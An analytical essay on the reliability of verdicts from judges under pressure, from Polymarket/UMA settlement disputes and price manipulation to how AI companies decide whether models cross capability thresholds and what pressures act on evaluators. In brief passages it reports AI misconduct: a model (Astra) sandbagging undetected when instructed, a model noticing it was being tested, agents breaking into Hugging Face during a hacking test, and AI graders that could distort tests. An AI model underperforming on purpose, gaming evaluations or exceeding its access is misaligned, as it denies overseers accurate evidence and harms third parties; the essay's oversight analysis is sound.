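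UMA says that 99.8% of its markets settle without dispute, and that disputed votes often end with more than 90% agreement. The first figure mostly reflects how many questions have obvious answers, and an attacker would choose a question that doesn't. Because UMA pays voters to agree, high agreement is also weak evidence that their votes are accurate.

### Two disputed verdicts

In March 2025, traders had about $7 million in a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the contract settled as "yes" although there was no official agreement. Polymarket admitted the settlement was premature and promised clearer rules, but defended the voting process. It also refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket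 suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

Suspicion fell on a large token holder. Another CoinDesk report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, identified an account called BornTooLate.eth, which had about 1.3 million tokens and voted "yes". The account was one of the five largest stakers, but it had only about 4% of the stake. By UMA's count, the staking contract held 34.6 million tokens on 13 March. The account could not have decided the vote alone, so many other holders must also have voted "yes", or the same person controlled other accounts.

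The report also found no sign that anyone had made a large profit, which is odd for a bribery or betting scheme. There is good evidence that the verdict was false, but not that someone bought or engineered it. Some voters may have chosen "yes" because they expected it to win and had an incentive to join the majority. The verdict also didn't make the tokens worthless, since they still sold for about $1.40 six months later.

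The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that UMA has since allowed only approved accounts to propose answers on Polymarket, though anyone can still challenge a proposal. This should reduce careless or premature proposals, but it doesn't change who votes once a dispute reaches the token holders.

The dispute in June 2026 was over a bitcoin sale by Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of the cryptocurrency. The Defiant put the market's size at $85 million. Strategy completed the sale before the contract's deadline of 11:59 p.m. but disclosed it after the deadline, in a regulatory filing on 1 June. While the dispute was open, "yes" traded at 12 cents and "no" at 89 cents, so traders expected a "no" vote even though the sale had happened in time.

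A voter could defend "yes" because the sale took place before the deadline, or "no" because the public had no proof of it by then. The analyst Eric Conner took the dispute as proof that UMA's voting was "structurally broken" and accused large holders of exploiting vague rules to rescue their own bets. The prices alone can't show whether he was right, because honest voters might also have read the rules narrowly.

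This kind of ambiguity helps an attacker on both sides of the inequality, because a corrupt vote that looks like a reasonable interpretation is less likely to be caught and its verdict is more likely to stand. A capability threshold that depends on whether a model gives "significant" help is similarly ambiguous. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported that a lawsuit in July 2026 alleged that Polymarket's method of settling contracts was open to manipulation.

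### Changing the question instead of the judges

Traders can also corrupt a verdict without influencing anyone who issues it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that paid out if the price of bitcoin was at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A trader could bet on either outcome and then buy or sell enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to bring it about.

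The contract used a price from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges and takes the middle value from several independent operators. A manipulator could influence all these apparent judges by moving the price on one large exchange, because traders quickly close any price gap with the others. Chainlink's operators could all report honestly and still deliver the price that the manipulator wanted.

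After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the outcome was nearly even, which is when pushing the price was most likely to change the outcome. Prices then partly reversed within ten seconds, as they would if the trades had not reflected real news about bitcoin's value.

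The researchers classed the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 periods, as manipulated. In normal periods, a side that traders gave at least a 90% chance of winning shortly before the end lost 1% of the time. In the manipulated periods, when the late trading pushed against that side, it lost 34% of the time. Hedging by dealers who had sold the contracts probably doesn't explain the difference, because they would have had little risk left to hedge when the outcome was almost certain.

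Dai and his co-authors identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same manipulated periods. The researchers selected the accounts by their profits and could not observe the traders' intentions, so some of the 821 may have belonged to traders who were just lucky.

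In a longer, fifteen-minute contract with the same settlement rule, late trading rose only 7% and there was no detectable effect on the price. Over a longer period, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting point for a last-second push to reverse the result, so p in the inequality is lower for the same expense.

On 14 August 2026, Polymarket began settling on the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of the price at a single instant. A push in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues applied the same method to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 likely manipulators, who had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. The same accounts made $8,000 over the next 79 days.

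Profits would have fallen somewhat anyway if some of those accounts had just been lucky, and the study had already drawn press attention to the scheme in July. But the unusual late trading also largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes against the favoured side won no more often than in normal periods. The researchers found no sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades across the full minute.

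## Who decides at the AI companies that a threshold has been crossed?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold work for the company that built it. Having several people judge offers little protection if the company can overrule them all. Outsiders may run tests and comment on drafts, but they don't vote. The companies differ in how much they say about who decides and in what their boards can do about a decision.

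### Anthropic: two executives

Anthropic records its determinations in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, its own subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and gaps in the evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with developing or releasing a model.

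After the two executives approve the report, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, along with the decision and the internal comments. Their approval is required only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, directors who disagreed would have to use their general authority over management. The Trust can also ask for an external review.

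Anthropic has some internal checks on the two executives. At least 200 employees see the Risk Report without redactions, though until July all staff with regular clearance did. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions, interprets the policy where it is unclear and receives reports of breaches. Because this gives one person a lot of power, Anthropic lets staff report to another executive instead, and a board member receives any complaint about the officer. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedure, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

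### OpenAI: an advisory group and a chief executive

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In May 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. The new framework overlaps with the older one but does not replace it. OpenAI wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

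At OpenAI, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results. Staff compile the automated scores for it in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI describes "not crossed" as a possible finding when those scores have stayed below levels the company set in advance. Whoever chooses the tests and sets those levels therefore has a large influence on which models get a closer look.

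The group's recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes all final decisions. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles the group's own decisions. Leadership can act without the group, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't delay a release by withholding its advice.

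OpenAI's board has more explicit power than Anthropic's. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But OpenAI does not promise to tell the committee whenever leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the committee may not learn of a disagreement in time to act on it.

It is also unclear who has been running the tests. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework does not name a team to run the tests, so OpenAI could reorganise this work without changing its written procedure.

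### Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific about who decides. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, is the latest version Google DeepMind lists. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Some areas also have lower Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

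Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and external experts "as needed". If the company concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets the company adjust a test after seeing the result, which is one of the easiest ways to bias a verdict.

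Before Google DeepMind releases a model generally, an "appropriate governance function" must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company does not say who sits on this body, who appoints them or whether the board hears about their decisions. Nor does it say who decides that a model has reached a critical level. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" but does not define them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google DeepMind may well have a detailed internal procedure, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had followed it.

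| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who runs the tests | Staff, and outsiders "as appropriate" | Staff, and outsiders if OpenAI wants deeper testing | Staff, and outside experts "as needed" |
| Who writes the assessment | Internal experts | Staff | Not stated |
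| Who advises | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated, beyond the experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee, after the group's finding | "Appropriate governance function" accepts the risk; not stated who finds a level reached |
| Who can overrule | Board and Trust must approve if the case rests on comparison with rivals | Board may reverse any decision | Not stated |
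| What the board sees | Report, decision and internal comments, after approval | The process, and reports on request | Not stated for individual models |
| What the company publishes | Risk Report, with each redaction disclosed | Test results and reasons for major releases, sometimes redacted | No promise of a public report; aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

### What evidence would settle a threshold?

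Knowing who decides does not help much if the question they must answer is vague. Anthropic once relied on tests it had specified in advance, but in October 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its best tests changed too often. It now says it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations it will base the decision on. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

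Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons of this kind. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and that the expertise belongs to perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide. The weapon would have to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The team is compared with one that has nothing better than the best AI models of 2023.

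A direct experiment would give some of these teams the model and others a world-leading specialist, then compare how far they got. As with the lower threshold, nobody can run that experiment safely. Part of it could be done with a harmless organism, but that would take so long that newer models would probably have replaced the one being tested. Evaluators therefore test parts of the work separately, and someone has to judge whether a model that does well on the parts could help a team enough to finish the whole project. Two honest experts could agree on every score and still disagree about this, for instance because one thinks the hardest part is a laboratory skill that none of the tests measured.

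The companies also use different baselines. For its threshold on helping novices, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. We therefore can't infer from one company's finding what another would have found about the same model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more precise. Anthropic's models cross it if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

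In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

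The first condition is hard to test without handing the company's research over to its models for months. Testing the second requires a common scale for the abilities of successive models and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Outsiders can check Anthropic's reasoning more easily than its facts, because most of the relevant data belongs to the company.

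In July 2026 Anthropic had to clarify whether the threshold would be crossed if AI sped up research while other sources of progress slowed down. Suppose progress without AI tools had fallen from a ninefold gain per year to a threefold gain, and the tools brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the speed of progress, but the field would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress without a model crossing the threshold.

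The other two companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and includes no figure.

At Anthropic, the executives' decision about whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold also affects whether an outsider must check their work. If they decide that it has, and the public Risk Report leaves out information that matters, Anthropic must commission an external review.

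### Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research

In February 2026 Anthropic was still using an older, lower threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

On 10 February Anthropic announced it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross the threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Ruling it out is hard because a junior researcher's job includes noticing that a result looks odd, asking for help at the right time and keeping a project going for weeks, and a test with a fixed answer captures little of this. The people best placed to judge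 whether a model can do the job are those who would supervise the junior researcher, and at Anthropic they work for the company that wants to release the model.

Anthropic relied on more than the verdict. On the same day, it published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. Such a report examines how a model might secretly undermine the work or the safeguards of the people using it. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That promise applied whichever way the verdict went, so a biased verdict would not have spared Anthropic the work.

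Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version replaced the threshold for entry-level research with the much higher one for replacing the entire research staff or doubling the speed of progress. It also added a separate threshold for sabotage, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and said the change broke promises many people had relied on.

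Risk Reports give outsiders more reasoning to examine than a verdict alone would, but the February verdict is now harder to check because Anthropic replaced the threshold. If Anthropic had kept it, the company would eventually have had to announce that some model had crossed it, and readers could have asked how much that model differed from Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since revised the new threshold twice, in April and July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

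### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about Astra, in the two stages described earlier. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a crossing. It based that announcement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and gave no scores. It announced its firm finding on 1 September.

Neither announcement says who made the decision. Both use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the chief executive. Under the framework, the group should have reviewed the evidence and leadership should have made the final decision. That may be what happened, but the announcements don't confirm it.

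The September evidence was much more detailed. A model meets the threshold if it can produce working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The 20 newer flaws in OpenAI's replacement test set were all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra's attack on the hardened browser took control of the computer when someone opened a file. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

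This is strong evidence that Astra can break into well-defended software. Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI decided that they do, although that answer was more burdensome for the company. One of the main worries about such tests is that a model might underperform on purpose, and OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when researchers told it to. Such deception can produce a false "not crossed", but it doesn't weaken this finding, because a model can't fake a working attack that it is unable to carry out.

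The consequences of crossing a threshold are harder to assess. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model reached a Critical threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August 2026 it did less, pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of tasks were still on hold, as was its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

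Some of this followed from an incident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company tightened its safeguards twice, once after the break-in and again after it determined that Astra might be Critical. The second round added encryption for stored copies of the model, alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, and an initial period of restricted use.

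OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had said it would halt development if a model was declared Critical before its safeguards were declared adequate, so announcing both together meant that this condition was never publicly met. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI started on the safeguards early to have them ready in time. However, a company that wanted to avoid a halt could also have held back a firm finding until the safeguards were finished, and the public record would look the same.

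OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August it was still promising an update, and on 1 September it applied the threshold as worded in 2025. On 18 November it published an account of its safeguards at each stage from training to release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

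### Acting as if a threshold were crossed

OpenAI made a precautionary determination in August. The company could not show whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied at least some of the safeguards that a crossing would require. Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports works similarly. Google DeepMind has written the same idea into one of its thresholds, which a model reaches when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

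The main argument for applying extra safeguards even when the verdict is uncertain is that it removes a reward for favouring the company. Suppose the safeguards would cost the company $50 million in delays. If they apply only to a model that has definitely crossed the threshold, an evaluator who changes a weak "crossed" to "uncertain" saves the company $50 million. If they also apply when the verdict is uncertain, that particular lie saves nothing.

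The company could still save the money with a verdict of "ruled out", so it would be tempted to reach that verdict instead. That verdict should be harder to fake, because showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than casting doubt on a worrying result. Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports removes even this temptation, because Anthropic must write a report if a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crosses the threshold. Anthropic still has to judge what "clearly" means, but general ability is much easier to compare than the ability to replace a researcher.

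Acting as a precaution also puts safeguards in place sooner. OpenAI tightened its controls after a few days of testing and took over three more weeks to reach a firm finding. If it had waited, staff would have spent those weeks working under weaker security with a model that turned out to be Critical.

The case against the practice is that it can replace a clear finding with discretion. There is always some chance that a model has crossed the threshold, so "cannot rule out" is meaningful only if the company states how large a chance it will accept, and OpenAI did not. The company also chooses which safeguards to apply. OpenAI's framework lists what follows when a model reaches the Critical threshold, but for a model that might reach it, the framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards without specifying them. A company could use this freedom to look careful while avoiding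 the most expensive measures.

A company that says only that it cannot rule out a crossing is also hard to prove wrong, because its statement holds whatever the model later does. If the company says instead that the model has not crossed, people can hold it to that claim if the model later helps someone cause serious harm. If companies treat one model after another as though it had crossed, governments and researchers may never learn when the dangerous ability actually arrived.

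These objections apply less to the Astra and Opus 4.6 cases than they might to others, because both companies also gave a firm answer. Anthropic published its verdict together with the precautionary report, and OpenAI followed its August warning with a finding 25 days later. Their frameworks did not require them to answer that quickly, and none of the three companies sets a deadline for replacing "cannot rule out" with a yes or a no.

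## What pressures act on the people who judge AI models?

Nobody has publicly reported a bribe or a threat aimed at a person who grades AI models for dangerous capabilities. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, since the threats against Emanuel Fabian became public only because he published them. The documented pressures on graders come from salaries, deadlines and managers and, for outside graders, from the need to stay on good terms with the company whose model they test. None of these requires anyone to break the law, and graders may give way to them without noticing.

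### Pay and shares

A great deal of money can depend on a few employees' judgement of a model. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying one model would cost only a fraction of this, because customers would keep paying for the models already on sale. If the new model were going to raise revenue by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $130 million, though some of those sales would be delayed rather than lost.

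Employees who own shares in their company can lose money by reporting a dangerous capability. If an evaluator holds $2 million in shares, and a finding that a model has crossed a threshold would lower the price by 5%, an honest report would cost the evaluator $100,000. This incentive exists without anyone offering a bribe, so there is no bribe to expose. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so its staff could watch the loss happen.

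Shares also give an evaluator a reason to be honest, because a catastrophe caused by a misjudged model could make them worthless. This incentive is probably weaker, because the benefit of a prompt release comes within weeks, while the catastrophe may never happen or may happen after the evaluator has sold the shares.

Some people who work on AI safety think that anyone who assesses a company's risks should refuse or sell its shares. Others answer that lower pay would lead researchers who care about both safety and money to work on making models more capable instead. Replacing the shares with cash of equal value would avoid much of that problem, though the company would still pay the assessors' salaries. Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in it, but its policy contains no such rule for the employees who draft its Risk Reports.

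### Deadlines and managers

A shorter deadline makes evaluators more likely to find that a model has not crossed a threshold, even if everyone reports honestly. Finding one way to make a model write a working attack shows that it can do so, but running out of time before finding one shows very little. Suppose a team has a 30% chance each week of finding the technique that reveals an ability. Its chance of having found the technique is 30% after one week and 76% after four.

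The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes OpenAI's response that its practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not "very fair".

Releases have since become more frequent. The newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly. More staff and more automated tests could make up for some of the lost time, but they would help less with slow work such as uplift studies.

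The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the same memo put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who has the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving. Glaese reports to Chen, so the executive in charge of research also oversees the teams whose findings could delay research results. The merger may have advantages, since safety staff who work closely with researchers could learn about a model's abilities earlier and get changes made faster.

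A manager may be able to change the outcome without overruling a finding, by asking for a second test whenever the first result is unwelcome. If a borderline model reaches the alarm score in half of all runs, and staff repeat each alarming run once and keep the alarm only if the repeat confirms it, the chance of an alarm falls from 50% to 25%. Each request for a repeat would look like good scientific practice. Nothing in the reports on OpenAI's reorganisation suggests that a manager there has done this.

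AI companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive argued that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra's development that summer is better evidence than his statement. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that work on safeguards is sometimes "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

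### What departing staff have said

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, had worked closely on the documents that report its determinations. He oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little time to be careful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and reports his view that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to adopt layers of protection like those in aviation and nuclear power, so that one person's mistake could not become a disaster.

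Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He objected to the speed and looseness of the work, which can produce a wrong verdict even when everyone acts in good faith. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

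Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, worked further from the grading, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

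Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to make AI systems reliably safe once they are much more capable than people. A senior employee could therefore publicly say something uncomfortable about the company and keep his job, at least at first. But agreeing about a general danger is easier than announcing that a particular model has failed a test the week before its launch.

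Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

These accounts come from people who gave up well-paid jobs, which makes them more credible, but they are not a representative sample, because contented staff have little reason to write essays about their employer and unhappy staff who stay have a reason to keep quiet. The accounts support the claim that people at both companies feel pressed for time, but none identifies a falsified determination.

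Employees also risk dismissal if they disclose too much. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information. It found no reported connection with Robinson's departure, and a company can have good reasons to dismiss someone for leaking. But an employee who wants to challenge a verdict may need to show outsiders confidential evidence without knowing how the company would respond. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop people from raising safety concerns.

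### Access that the company can withdraw

Outside evaluators usually need a company's approval to see an unreleased model, even though their jobs don't depend on it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three covered models that anyone can download, made by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

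An evaluator might soften its criticism of a company for fear that the company would refuse to share its next model. Without that access, the evaluator would lose part of its purpose. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and in September it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. This is evidence against that fear, but one case cannot show how a company would react to a finding that stopped a launch.

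The quality of access matters too. In its tests of GPT-4, METR could not train the model further for particular tasks and never saw the final version. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI also shared information about incidents inside the company.

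METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurements of the model were unreliable, so it based this conclusion partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. An honest outside evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company supplies a misleading selection of results.

Outside evaluators also work to the company's timetable. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, had too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo often saw the model remark that it was being tested, which made the results hard to interpret. New experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo was right not to give a reassuring verdict based on weak evidence, but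 Anthropic still released the model.

### Confidentiality and review before publication

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of that work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it had found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a model's release.

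By June 2026 METR could publish far more, but OpenAI kept some control. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information.

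OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on unpublished information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator can remove a troublesome sentence before sending the draft. METR told readers about the veto in a report that OpenAI approved, which is evidence against such self-censorship in this case. If a company did block a finding, outsiders might see only a shorter report, or none at all.

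METR has also described what it left out of an earlier report, its GPT-5 evaluation. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, explained that the redactions covered longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of them affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust him on this, but they know what kind of information is missing.

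Anthropic's written terms give external reviewers more freedom to publish than OpenAI's terms gave METR. Anthropic's reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing an entire conclusion if it depended on a confidential fact.

The evaluator METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy makes leaks less likely and makes it harder for an outsider to work out whom to bribe, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if someone changed a result.

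### Money, free computing and jobs

METR takes no payment for its assessments. According to its "About" page, most of its funding comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies to run their models.

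Free tokens create less dependence than a fee would, because METR can't pay salaries with them. But large evaluations use a lot of computing, so an evaluator that lost its free tokens would have to raise more money or run fewer tests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, paid for the time of the outside groups that tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model in early 2024. The effect of such payments on verdicts is easier to study in industries with a longer history of inspection.

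Evaluators and AI companies also compete for the same staff. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has explained that it must hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and must compete with those companies on pay. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI later has a reason to avoid antagonizing it now. Nobody has shown that this incentive changed a METR finding. Preventing people from moving between evaluators and companies would make skilled testers harder to find, because many of the people who know how to bring out a model's full ability learned to do so at an AI company.

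Barnes used to work at OpenAI. She has written that the company did not let her donate her remaining shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of whatever they turned out to be worth, which removed most but not all of her financial interest. When METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in the relevant assessment so that readers can take it into account.

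### Government evaluators

A government institute does not depend on company money. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and taxpayers fund it. The institute withholds some of its testing methods from the companies, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests, but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

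Ministers, however, control the institute's budget and remit. In February 2025 the British government dropped the name AI Safety Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

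These decisions changed the institutes' priorities, which elected governments are entitled to set. Neither involved a minister altering a finding about a particular model. But staff can see from them how quickly a politician can redirect their work. A government seeking investment from an AI company also might not welcome a damaging report about that company.

The British institute also funds METR and works with it as a partner, so matching verdicts from the two would not be completely independent. METR has many other donors and would probably survive losing the institute's support, but their shared methods and working relationship could still lead them to make the same mistake.

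### AI systems that help with the grading

AI systems now help to build, run and score tests of other AI systems. An AI evaluator doesn't face financial or career pressure, but it can distort the evidence at each stage. For example, it could write tasks that fail to measure the dangerous ability, or run the tests without the techniques that bring out a model's best performance.

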